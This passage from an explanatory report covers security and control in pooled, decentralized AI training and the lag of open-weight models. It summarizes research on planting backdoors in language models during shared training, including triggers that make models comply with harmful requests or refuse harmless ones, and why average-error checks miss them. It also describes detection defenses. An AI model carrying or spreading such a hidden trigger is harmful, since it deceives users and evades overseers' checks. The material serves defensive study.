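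In simulations, the ratings were correctly higher for a participant who processed twice as much data and lower for one who had fallen three rounds behind, though neither was an attacker. Lidin and colleagues also report that equalizing the updates' sizes greatly reduced the influence of misbehaving participants. Covenant AI's finished model is further evidence that Gauntlet can handle ordinary faults and laziness, but nobody knows whether a capable saboteur ever tried to spoil the run.

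### Averages that resist outliers

Another defense is to change how the network combines updates. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025) describes the aim as keeping the combined gradient as close as possible to the one honest participants alone would have produced. In this field, "Byzantine" describes participants who may misbehave in any way. One method, the trimmed mean, drops the highest and lowest values for each parameter before averaging.

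Suppose four honest participants send 0.20, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.30 for one parameter, and an attacker sends 50. The average is 10.2, but it falls to 0.28 if the highest and lowest values are dropped first.

No such method can work reliably once attackers make up half of the participants, as *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) notes, because no one can tell from the numbers which half is honest. The trimmed mean also works poorly with compression like Covenant AI's. Each participant chooses only 64 of every 4,096 values to send, so with 17 participants, a typical parameter receives a value from at most one of them. Trimming would discard many of these lone values, honest or not. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* avoids this by having a server tell everyone which positions to send.

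Pipeline networks need a different defense, because participants in different stages pass activations to one another instead of averaging them. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) proposes one from Pluralis. Trusted machines between the stages keep a running average of what normally passes through and measure how far each worker's output is from it. A worker whose output falls outside the usual range five times is removed, though occasional lapses are forgiven. An extreme deviation leads to an immediate ban.

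### Experiments with dishonest participants

Several research groups have added dishonest participants to pooled training. Dolatabadi and colleagues tried to disrupt pre-training. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) targeted reinforcement learning. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) gave an attacker control of one stage of a model during fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) studied organizations that fine-tune a model together without a central server.

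| Experiment | Dishonest share | Effect without a defense | Effect with a defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolatabadi and colleagues | 25% of each stage | Error of 3.9 to 11.8, compared with 3.8 normally | Error of 3.8 to 4.0 |
| Blagoev and colleagues | 25% | Unwanted content in about half to nearly all answers, or answers twice as long | Only the overlong answers got through |
| Ersoy and colleagues | One of four stages | Model answered 94% of harmful requests that contained a secret word | None tested; over 60% after later safety training |
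| Biswas and colleagues | One of 16 nodes | Attacker's neighbors refused 48% to 63% of harmless requests that contained a secret word | At most 2.2% |

These models had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and only Dolatabadi and colleagues trained theirs from scratch. The results may not carry over exactly to a long training run with a much larger model.

Crude sabotage looks manageable. Dolatabadi and colleagues' system caught most attacks quickly, and the attacks it never caught raised the error by less than 0.2. When they increased the share of dishonest workers to 37.5% and mixed different attacks, the system still found about nine in ten attackers. But between 8% and 18% of the workers it flagged were honest, and in one test with a larger model, more than half were. Volunteers probably won't come back if the network bans their machines by mistake.

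The defense also assumed trusted machines between the stages, honest owners of the first and last stages, and no attackers during the first 1,000 steps.

Reinforcement learning is vulnerable because the network usually gives each answer a single score. If the final result is correct, the training also rewards everything else in the answer, including anything a dishonest participant has slipped in. Blagoev and colleagues found two defenses that worked. Participants can check whether the shared model would plausibly have produced the text, which is similar to the checks in INTELLECT-2, or have another language model judge it. Neither defense stopped answers that were correct but needlessly long, because honest answers can also be long. A length limit would help but might cut off some good answers.

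### Hidden behavior and average error

Gauntlet's main test is based on the idea that a useful update lowers the model's average error. This is a reasonable test of effort, but it can't show that an update is safe. An attacker can do honest work that improves the model and also add a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger.

The hidden behavior affects the test score only if its trigger appears in the sample of text. Even if the trigger appeared in one passage in a million, and the error on that passage were ten times the normal level, the average error would rise by only about 0.0009%. Ordinary variation between samples would hide this increase.

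In an experiment by Ersoy and colleagues, the attacker controlled one quarter of a model with a billion parameters and never saw the text that went in or came out. The model's error on ordinary financial conversations hardly changed, so an organizer who monitored only that error would have noticed nothing wrong. But when the attacker's trigger was present, the share of harmful requests the model handled safely fell from 80% to 6%.

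The same limit applies to the mathematical guarantee in *SENTINEL*. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that attackers who stay below the detection threshold can move the model only a limited distance from a good solution. The proof concerns how well training converges, and a model with a nearly optimal average error can still contain a backdoor.

Ersoy's experiment doesn't prove that anyone could plant a backdoor in a run like Covenant AI's, because the attacker held the only copy of a stage. Covenant AI averaged about 17 updates per round, which would dilute each one. But dilution was not enough to protect the nodes that Biswas and colleagues studied. One dishonest node in 16 spread the backdoor to others that had never trained on a poisoned example, and those nodes passed it on. The worst-affected honest node refused 78% of requests with the trigger, compared with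 5% without an attacker. Almost nothing seemed wrong for the first twelve rounds, and then the refusal rate climbed steeply.

Biswas and colleagues' defense, Chorus, looks at behavior directly:

1. Each node shows a neighbor's model an example in which an odd word leads to a refusal. A model with a backdoor copies this pattern much more readily than a clean one.
2. All the nodes that received the same model compare results and vote on whether to reject it.
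3. They also search for refusal phrases that the model may have memorized, and test how it reacts to them.

Each test alone missed 8% to 10% of the attacker's updates in the main experiment, but together they missed none. Chorus rejected at most 4.7% of honest updates. An earlier method that screened for unusual numbers rejected over a third of honest updates and missed up to a quarter of the attacker's.

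Chorus can be used without knowing the trigger, but it requires a rough idea of the behavior to test for. Its tests check for refusals, so a backdoor that made a model write insecure code or give false medical advice would need different tests. Nobody can list every behavior an attacker might choose.

Removing a backdoor afterwards is unreliable too. In Ersoy's experiment, safety training erased a cruder version of the backdoor, but the more careful version survived in most cases. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds that such training deactivates earlier backdoors instead of eliminating them.

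Companies also face some of this risk, because they train on text that strangers wrote. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* cites earlier work in which poisoning less than 1% of the examples planted an almost perfect backdoor. But a company can filter its data and keep outsiders away from the model's parameters, while an open network lets them change the parameters directly.

### One actor posing as many

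Most of these defenses assume that attackers are a minority. Robust averaging needs an honest majority overall, SENTINEL needs one in every stage, and Chorus needs one among each node's neighbors. But the software counts accounts, so one person could outnumber the honest participants by opening enough of them.

An honest majority in every stage is harder to guarantee than an honest majority overall. If 80 machines are spread at random over five stages of 16 and a quarter of them are hostile, the attackers have about a 7% chance of holding at least half of some stage, and every reshuffle gives them another chance. In Pluralis's run, the company had four of its own machines in each middle stage, which made this less likely.

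The usual defense against one person posing as many participants is to make each identity require substantial resources. Gauntlet does this by giving every participant different data to train on, so posing as ten participants takes roughly ten times the hardware. It also pays in proportion to the square of a participant's score. If scores rose in proportion to hardware, ten machines would earn 100 units (10²) as one participant, but only ten units in total (10 × 1²) as ten separate participants.

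This discourages people who want a larger reward, but someone who wanted to corrupt the model might accept the lower pay because extra identities bring extra influence. With about 17 updates in each round of Covenant AI's run, nine well-rated identities would have been a majority. Most people couldn't afford nine servers with eight B200s each, but a government or a large criminal group could buy or rent them.

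Pluralis relies more on controlling who gets in. Avraham and colleagues describe how Agora's gatekeeper, the Authorizer, handles a newcomer:

1. The newcomer logs in. The Authorizer checks the machine's memory and connection, whether other machines can reach it, and whether it is running an unmodified copy of the official program.
2. It assigns the machine to a stage that needs help, so newcomers can't choose which part of the model they handle.
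3. It issues a credential that contains the machine's identity, a public key and an expiry date, and signs it with a secret key of its own.
4. Whenever two machines connect, each checks the other's credential and makes the other prove that it holds the matching private key. A stolen copy of the credential is useless without that key.

Credentials expire quickly, so the operator can remove a participant by refusing to renew theirs. The machines check one another's credentials without contacting the Authorizer, so it doesn't slow down training.

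This makes it much harder for an outsider to get in, but an admitted participant can still cheat. The owner of a computer controls everything on it and may be able to pass the software check, then tamper with the program. Banning someone also does little to stop them if new accounts are easy to get, because they can come back under another name. A thief would also use several accounts to try to collect all the stages of a protocol model.

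### What the volunteers risk

Participants have to trust the network too, since they install its program and let it run for days or weeks. BOINC projects digitally sign their programs, so someone who breaks into a project's server can't easily send malware to thousands of homes. The signature doesn't protect participants if the project itself is dishonest or careless.

Agora requires more of contributors than a typical BOINC project does. They have to open a network port to other machines, and their computers regularly report their memory use, bandwidth and other measurements. A public dashboard shows where the nodes are and gives live data on individual machines, which helps contributors check that their computers are working. Everyone else can also see that a set of powerful machines is online and running the same software, and a single flaw in that software could expose all of them.

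Pooled reinforcement learning on programming tasks adds another danger. In the setup that Blagoev and colleagues describe, every participant scores the answers it receives, which for code can mean running it against tests. A participant would then be running strangers' programs and would need to isolate them from the rest of the computer.

People who use a pooled model face a different risk, because the machine running the first stage receives their words and the machine running the last stage produces the reply. Dolatabadi and colleagues assume that both machines have honest owners, partly for this reason. If volunteers ran these stages, a user's private questions could end up on a stranger's computer.

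### What a whitelist gains and loses

A whitelist helps with several of these problems. If the organizers know who each participant is, one actor can't easily pose as ten, and a banned participant can't easily return under a new name. Participants also have a reputation to lose and may have signed a contract. The organizers can then use lighter checks, as in the 2021 volunteer run.

Limiting participation to an approved list does less against faulty hardware, and very little if an approved participant's computer is hacked. A patient attacker could also behave well enough to gain approval. Organizers who skip the technical checks because they trust everyone on the list would be especially vulnerable to this.

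Whitelisting participants makes a run less open, and *Covenant-72B* argues that such runs fall short of fully democratic participation. A whitelist shuts out people who want to stay anonymous or have no track record, and somebody has to decide whom to approve.

How much this matters depends on the size of the network. Checking the identities of Covenant AI's few dozen participants would have taken a few days' work and probably excluded few people beyond those already ruled out by the hardware requirement. A network of 300,000 home computers couldn't vet its members that way, so it would need automatic defenses against hidden behavior as well as laziness.

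A network could also let anyone generate text for reinforcement learning, where the work is easy to check, but let only approved participants calculate the gradients. Strangers could then run most of the machines without having direct access to the model's parameters. They could still try to plant harmful content in the text, so the network would have to check the content as well as which model produced it.

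## Whether a counterweight needs to match the frontier

People who run a model that someone else has trained avoid most of these problems, because no stranger can change its parameters. They also need far less computing power than a frontier company. But their model is weaker, and they depend on whoever trained it to keep publishing new ones.

### How far behind open models are

The usual way to measure the lag is to take the best open-weight model on a given day and find out when a closed model first did as well. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this on December 3, 2026, with an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis:

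| Model | Weights | Score | Days behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Closed | 368 | — |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, China) | Open | 337 | 93 |
| Ergo (Amazon, US) | Open | 323 | 177 |

Open models' lag behind the frontier depends on when you measure it. The lag was only 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on November 4, and it will keep growing until someone publishes a better open model.

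Epoch AI averaged the lag of open models behind closed ones over every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and got four months. Test scores are uncertain, so it recalculated them many times from randomly resampled results. It counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This standard is generous, because a model can meet it and still probably be worse. When Epoch AI required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher than the closed model's, the lag rose to six months.

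Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from the maker of the Firefox browser, uses the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open ones could. The length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months on Mozilla's estimate, so the lag is:

5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

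Open models are further behind in some fields. Lee and Barry (2026) found a lag of six to seven months in hacking and security skills (*Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*). The UK's AI Security Institute put the lag there at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). On a test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture, the lag was about seven months (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*).

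The true lag is probably somewhat longer than these estimates. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their makers work harder at raising scores on the public ones. The leading companies also have stronger models that they don't release.

An average can also hide large differences between tasks. Mozilla found that open models matched closed ones at building websites. But in professional knowledge work, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3, Moonshot's July model, by 92 points on a chess-style rating. Under the usual formula for such ratings, that lead means graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time.

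A trend line on one index is weak evidence that the lag will soon disappear. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended such a line, which reached zero on the date in the title. Dborin didn't take this too seriously, because the average lag across 18 separate tests had stayed flat at just under five months. On December 3, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a related index.

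The US government had Fable 5 withdrawn in June. If the ban had been permanent, downloadable models a few months behind the frontier would have softened its effect. Less than five months after the shutdown, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher than Fable 5 on Raschka's index. Most users, though perhaps not security teams, could have managed with a weaker model until then.

### Useful models take much less computing

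Pooled training runs have used about a thousandth as much computing as the largest documented frontier run, but good open models don't need anything like that much either. Epoch AI's index covers several models for which it has also estimated the computing used in training:

| Model | Released | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
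| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5, released six months after Grok 4, scored about the same with roughly a ninetieth of the computing. Epoch AI calls its figures for the two closed models speculative, and the margins of error on the scores overlap. But even if the estimate for Grok 4 were several times too high, the difference in computing would still be very large.

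This makes the second test, training useful open models, look much more achievable for a pooled network than the first. Training Kimi K2.5 took only about 12 times as much computing as training Covenant AI's 72-billion-parameter model. About 13,000 machines as fast as the outside ones in Pluralis's run could do the arithmetic for Kimi K2.5 in 100 days, not counting any penalty for training many copies. Volunteer projects have attracted more computers than that, though few with such powerful graphics cards.

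But Moonshot also had paid researchers and chips for experiments, and Kimi K2.5 is no longer a leading open model. Its successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*.

Developers don't seem to regard quality as the main problem with open models. In Mozilla's 2026 survey of about 1,400 developers, 17% named poor performance as a challenge, while 27% named the cost of computing and infrastructure. Half used both open and closed models. This fits the argument that most work doesn't need the best model, but it also suggests that people still want a closed model for some of their work.

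### The companies that publish open models

Companies make nearly all of the strongest open models, and most of those companies are Chinese. Mozilla looked at traffic on OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to many models, and found that eight of the ten models that handled the most text in August 2026 had open weights. Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter makes it easy to switch to a cheaper model, so open models may be less popular elsewhere.

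Downloads show the same pattern. Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of a year's downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026) reports more than 3 billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. Both articles come from outlets that belong to the Chinese state or Communist Party, but the numbers come from Hugging Face, an American company. The number of downloads is not the number of users, since one automated system can download the same model thousands of times.

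The Chinese companies have commercial reasons for giving their models away. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu (Z.ai), who says that open models made the company famous and brought in paying customers. Li also says American customers would not accept a Chinese company's online service unless the model was open. Publishing weights also helps the Chinese government. Outside developers improve the models for free, which partly makes up for China's shortage of chips, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to models they can inspect.

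These reasons could stop applying. ByteDance already keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has gone back and forth on publishing its weights. In January 2026, Alibaba's engineers reportedly wanted to publish weights in full, while its managers cared more about revenue from selling access. After several closed releases, the company announced in August that it would publish the weights of its largest model, the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max (Zhang 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*).

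Some open model licenses already require a separate agreement from businesses above a certain revenue (Lambert, 2026, *Open Language Models*). For Kimi K3, the threshold is $20 million and applies to companies that run the model for others. Goldman Sachs expects that Chinese developers could start charging cloud platforms to host their open models (Dina, 2026, *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*). A volunteer network would not reach such a threshold, but many people use open models through commercial hosts, who would probably pass on the cost.

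The Chinese government may also limit exports of AI technology. On October 16, 2026, two ministries published a draft that would prohibit exports of 14 technologies and restrict exports of 26 others, in AI, biomedicine and solar power (Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*). Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI, including large language models. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. The controls would apply to transferring the technology or running it on servers abroad.

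For anyone who wants a counterweight, this is the wrong way around, because a website can cut off its foreign users at any time.

So far, the draft has not stopped open releases. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing by October 22, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights two weeks later. The controls were still a proposal in early November, according to China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026). *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not yet decided how to balance them. One Chinese legal scholar has proposed three tiers: ordinary models would only have to be registered, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay closed.

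American companies offer some protection against losing access to new open models. Amazon published Ergo's weights on December 1, and Meta has also returned to open weights. But if every company stopped publishing weights tomorrow, the best open model would be about 15 months behind the frontier a year later, assuming that closed models kept improving and nobody else trained a replacement.

### What Switzerland trained on a public supercomputer

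Public bodies are the most obvious candidates to train a replacement, and Switzerland has shown that they can. Its universities and national supercomputing center trained a language model called Apertus on Alps, a publicly owned supercomputer in Lugano, with funding from the Swiss government (USI's *Apertus* (2025)). Apertus comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

Apertus is much more open than Kimi or Qwen. Anyone can use it commercially, and EPFL's *Apertus* explains that outsiders can inspect every part of the training process. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open-weight releases and found that none included all the training data information that the standard definition of open source requires.

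The developers trained the larger model on about 15 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 Nvidia GH200 chips, each roughly as fast as an H100. They estimate that such a run takes about 90 days, or 8.8 million chip-hours. The usual formula gives 6 × 70 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 13 times as much computing as Covenant AI's run and slightly more than Kimi K2.5's.

But Apertus is much less capable than Kimi K2.5. In its developers' own comparison across six tests of general language understanding, the 70-billion-parameter model averaged 67.5%, against 67.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which was already more than a year old, and 69.8% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. On two tests that Covenant AI also used, Covenant's model scored about the same as Apertus despite a much smaller training run: 81.6% against 81.9% on questions about everyday physical tasks, and 75.9% against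 73.3% on working out what a word refers to.

Some of this gap comes from deliberate choices. About 40% of Apertus's training text was in languages other than English, and most of these tests don't measure ability in those languages. The developers also left out material from websites that had opted out of AI training, including those that opted out after the text was collected. Kimi K2.5 also gets more out of the same amount of computing because it uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, and Moonshot put much more effort into reinforcement learning.

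A lack of public computing power didn't keep Apertus from doing better. Alps has 10,752 of these chips. Running all of them for 100 days at 30% of their rated speed would provide about 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for almost five training runs the size of Kimi K2.5's. But Alps also serves climate scientists, physicists and many others, so one project can't have the whole machine for three months.

A public model also needs computers to run on. With help from over 40 volunteers, Public AI launched a free service for Apertus when the model was released, and reported more than 15,000 users in the first week. Six partners in five countries provided the computing. One was Amazon's cloud business, so the service relied partly on a hyperscaler.

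Current AI, an international partnership founded at the Paris AI summit in 2025, has since built an experimental chatbot on Apertus in seven weeks. The partnership aims to raise $2.5 billion over five years, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot*. That is a large sum for a public project, but Anthropic spends that much on computing and infrastructure in a little over three weeks.

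### Public compute in Europe and the United States

The European Union is building on a larger scale. By October 2025 it had selected 19 "AI factories", centers that combine a supercomputer with technical support. Researchers, start-ups and other small companies can apply for computing time, which is often free. The largest machine in the program is JUPITER in Germany, with about 24,000 GH200 chips.

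The European Commission also wants up to five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced AI chips each, built together with private companies and supported by a €20 billion investment fund. Compared with Colossus 2 and its 1.1 million or so H100-equivalents, the public machines look like this:

| Site | Status | AI chips | H100-equivalents | Colossus 2 is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alps | Running | 10,752 | about 11,000 | 100 times |
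| JUPITER | Running | about 24,000 | about 24,000 | 46 times |
| One EU gigafactory | Planned | about 100,000 | about 230,000 | 5 times |

The last row assumes chips as fast as Nvidia's B200, and newer ones would do better. On that assumption, all five gigafactories together would have roughly as much computing power as Colossus 2 has today. SpaceXAI will have expanded by the time the gigafactories open, and private partners may want much of the gigafactories' capacity for themselves.

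JUPITER is already large enough for a serious training run, though. In 100 days it could supply about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. For such a run, Europe would have to reserve the whole machine, hire a team to build the model, and pay for the experiments beforehand. So far Europe has mostly divided its computing among many smaller projects, which is fairer to applicants but can't produce a leading open model.

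In the United States, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024. Researchers and teachers at American institutions apply for time on existing government-funded supercomputers or for computing donated by companies. At the launch, Nvidia promised support worth $30 million and Microsoft $20 million. Together, these pledges would pay for about 11 hours of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure. The program is useful to a university group that needs a few dozen chips, but it was never big enough to train a rival to company models. It also relies partly on gifts from firms that a counterweight is supposed to offset.

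Institutions could also combine their machines. The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and research organizations that IBM and Meta launched in 2023, plans to do this in Project Tapestry, which would train one shared model across its partners' sites. The training would be decentralized, but the institutions would know one another and probably have fast connections.

Ten partners, each with a machine as large as Alps, would still be far from the frontier, because together they would have about a tenth of Colossus 2's computing power. If each trained its own copy of a model and they merged the results with DiLoCo, their effective share would fall to about a sixteenth, because training separate copies is less efficient. That would still be enough to train a model far larger than Apertus, and each partner would have to contribute only part of its machine.

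### Running a model on shared machines

A model that anyone may download is not much use to people who can't run it. Even at 4 bits each, Kimi K3's parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 18 H100s or 59 graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each.

Petals, a system from the research community behind the BLOOM language model, lets people share this burden over the internet. It works like the pipelines in decentralized training, but without gradients:

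1. Each volunteer's machine loads a few consecutive layers of the model and lists them in a shared directory.
2. The user's computer chooses a chain of machines that together hold every layer. It converts the prompt into lists of numbers and sends them to the first machine.
3. Each machine runs its layers, passes on the result, and remembers what it needs about the earlier text so that only the newest token has to travel.
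4. The user's computer turns the final numbers into the next token, then sends that token through the chain again.

If a machine drops out, the user's computer finds another with the same layers and sends it the saved inputs, so the answer doesn't have to start over.

Bandwidth is hardly a problem. With Llama 2 70B, each token is a list of 8,192 numbers, or about 131 kilobits at 16 bits per number. A home connection can upload that in about two milliseconds. The delay between machines matters much more, because one token must pass through the whole chain before work on the next can start.

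Petals's developers report speeds of up to six tokens per second for Llama 2 70B and about one per second for BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. At those speeds, a 500-token answer takes about a minute and a half with Llama and more than eight minutes with BLOOM. That was acceptable for a chatbot in 2023, but many current models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and 10,000 tokens would take almost half an hour even at six per second.

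Larger models would be slower still. If Kimi K3 were split across 59 home machines, with a delay of 20 milliseconds between one machine and the next, every token would spend about 1.2 seconds in transit. Generating 10,000 tokens would take more than three hours, not counting computing time. The network could serve many users at once by working on their tokens in parallel, but no individual answer would arrive any faster.

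AI Horde avoids the delay of splitting a model across machines by having each volunteer run a complete open model that creates images or text. A central service sends each request to a machine that can handle it. Volunteers earn points called "kudos", which move their own requests up the queue. People who contribute nothing can still use AI Horde but wait longer. This arrangement is simple and robust, but it works only for models that fit on one volunteer's machine.

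### The co-operative trials of 2026

Two organizers in England, Doug Belshaw and Tom Watson, have been trying to find out whether a group could run AI for itself. In July 2026 they announced a test of co/core, an AI co-operative whose members process each other's requests and keep a public record of completed jobs. In September they switched to SwarmLLM, which divides one model among the computers in a shared room and gives faster machines larger slices (Belshaw and Watson (2026), in *FIELD STATION experiment #001, revised*). They planned a one-hour online session for September 15.

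Belshaw and Watson asked practical questions, such as whether the system was slow and what it demanded of people's computers. They don't expect laptops to rival a data center. The session let people see the machinery that chatbot users don't normally see. Participants can learn a good deal from a trial of this size, but it can't show whether a co-operative would keep running once the novelty wore off. The record of volunteer computing suggests that many members would leave.

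A group that wants a say over its AI could buy or rent one server instead of pooling its members' laptops, and decide together which open model to run and who may use it. The server would be faster than a chain of laptops and easier to maintain. Mozilla found that the best model that fits on one server scored only ten points below the leader on Artificial Analysis's main index. But the group would need money to start, which it wouldn't if it pooled laptops.

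### Who can read the text

Shared inference also has a privacy problem that faster connections can't solve. On AI Horde, the volunteer's machine receives the prompt itself. The standard software doesn't display it, but the owner could modify the software to show it. Petals sends only lists of numbers, but whoever runs the first layers can work out the original words because they know how the model encodes each one.

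The usual remedy is for people to share machines only with others they trust. Petals lets a group set up a private network, and SwarmLLM promises that participants' words do not leave the room. Their words may still reach the other computers in the room, which could be anywhere if the session is online. This is fine for a group working on a shared document, but not for medical records or documents from a legal dispute, unless the other members are allowed to see them.

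A company can also read the text users send to its servers, but it is bound by contracts and legal duties, it has a reputation to lose, and business customers can sue it. An anonymous volunteer faces none of these constraints. Replacing one large company with many unknown hosts can therefore put private material at greater risk.

Running a small model on one's own device removes the problem, because the text never leaves the device. It also works without an internet connection, and no one else can withdraw the model. But small models perform worse. On the same index, the best model that runs on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below the leader, more than twice the drop from using one server.

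For some jobs, a counterweight doesn't need to match the frontier. Mozilla gives the example of East African farmers who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a mobile signal. A frontier model they couldn't reach wouldn't help them much. Larger open models that fit on a home graphics card can also handle plenty of everyday writing and programming.

Petals and its successors therefore have a fairly narrow role. They suit people who need a model too big for their own machine, can't afford to rent one, can wait for answers, and don't mind who reads their text. These systems would matter more if commercial hosts stopped offering open models, for example because a government ordered them to.

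### Whether a collection of smaller systems adds up

In *Maybe it's time for lots of little indie AIs to take over* (2026), the technologist Anil Dash hopes for many small AIs from responsible makers instead of one rival to ChatGPT. The October 2026 report by the Decentralization Research Center is the broadest attempt to show that such systems exist. It includes interviews, a map of working systems, and three case studies, each written by the organization it describes. Those organizations are OpenMined, which builds privacy software; the Ethereum Foundation, which supports a blockchain; and Civic AI.

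This method is good for finding out what people are building and why, but much weaker for finding out how well the systems work or how many people use them. One of the report's findings is that concentration "need not be the endpoint of development". A map of existing alternatives can support that as a possibility, but it can't show that the alternatives are growing faster than the companies.

The report also finds that most of the alternatives fall outside the safety debate, which concerns a few frontier systems. That seems right for a phone app that recognizes plant diseases, but it is less convincing for the large open-weight models that many other alternatives depend on. If these models are six or seven months behind the frontier in cyber skills, they will soon be able to do whatever worried people about last spring's frontier model, and users can remove their safeguards.

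A different argument starts from the premise that the alternatives will never catch up. An essay that Belshaw quotes in *The concentration of power in AI labs* argues that nothing can undo the concentration of frontier training, but institutions that use AI can still restrain the companies that make it. If hospitals, schools, unions and local governments each set their own conditions, a company has to satisfy many demanding customers instead of winning over one regulator.

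This works only if customers can credibly threaten to leave, and open models that are only a few months behind make that threat more believable. The threat is weakest where customers need the very best model, and it would also be weaker if they had built their work around one company's tools. According to Mozilla's survey, open models reach production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, mostly because they are harder to deploy and maintain.

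By the four tests of a counterweight, the routes compare as follows:

| Route | Matches the frontier | Produces useful open models | Keeps AI within reach after a withdrawal | Gives contributors a say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' open weights | No, about three to seven months behind | Yes | Yes, for models already published | No |
| Public compute | No | Partly: Apertus is fully open but well behind company models | Partly: it could host open models, but has limited room for users | Indirectly, through governments and universities |
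| Shared inference | No, it trains nothing | No | Partly: slow for large models, and hosts may read the text | Yes, over how the group runs a model |
| A small model on one's own device | No | No, it uses other people's | Yes, with a clear loss of quality | Only over one's own copy |

Open weights from companies contribute most toward meeting the second and third tests, but the companies can stop publishing them whenever they like. Public compute is the best protection against that. Existing public machines are large enough to train a good open model, so governments would mainly have to add a permanent team and a long reservation on one machine.

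The fourth test has the least to do with the frontier. Mozilla describes a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for its own language, which has almost no commercial market. The broadcaster wrote the license so that the recordings stay with the communities that gave them. By supplying the data, those communities gained more say over their model than any user of Kimi or Apertus has over those models.

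## Who controls a pooled network

People who lend computing power to a language model have so far had much less say over the model than those Māori communities have over theirs. A training run can use machines belonging to hundreds of owners while one company makes all the decisions.

### Six points of control

In any training run, somebody has to choose the data and design, admit machines, judge the work, host the files, pay out rewards and decide what happens to the finished weights. The two largest runs of 2026 divided these powers very differently:

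| Decision | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Data and design | Covenant AI | Pluralis |
| Admitting machines | Anyone with the hardware could register on the Bittensor blockchain | Pluralis's Authorizer, which also placed each machine in a stage |
| Judging and combining work | A validator program picked the updates for each round | Pluralis's own machines calculated every average |
| Hosting files | Participants' storage accounts at Cloudflare | Pluralis's cloud storage |
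| Rewards | Bittensor, in tokens | A contribution score and ranking on Pluralis's dashboard |
| Weights | Public, under an Apache license | One stage for each contributor, and every stage for Pluralis |

Pluralis controlled every aspect of the run, and could change the hardware requirements, how fast participants could join and the maximum number of participants while it was under way. Avraham and colleagues say that "this run was not decentralized", though they hope to do without a central operator eventually.

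They also write that no single party ever has the full weights, which was true only of the contributors. Pluralis had machines in all seven stages and regularly saved copies of their work, so it could have assembled the whole model.

Covenant AI shared more of the control, but it still chose the training text and decided what to change when the model stopped improving. Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of the Bittensor network, was one of six people who wrote Gauntlet, the scoring system used to judge participants.

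A position gives its holder more power when the others cannot easily replace them. Covenant AI could have moved its files from Cloudflare to another host. Its participants could have left and continued without Covenant AI, because *Covenant-72B* promises the intermediate saved copies as well as the final model, but they would have needed enough servers and an organizer. A Pluralis contributor who disagreed with the company could only leave, without a usable model.

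### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

Bittensor, which pays people in TAO for AI work, is divided into subnets, each with its own task, owner and token. According to Proof of Talk, a conference organizer, 41% of a subnet's new tokens went to the people who do the work, 41% to validators and their backers, and 18% to the owner.

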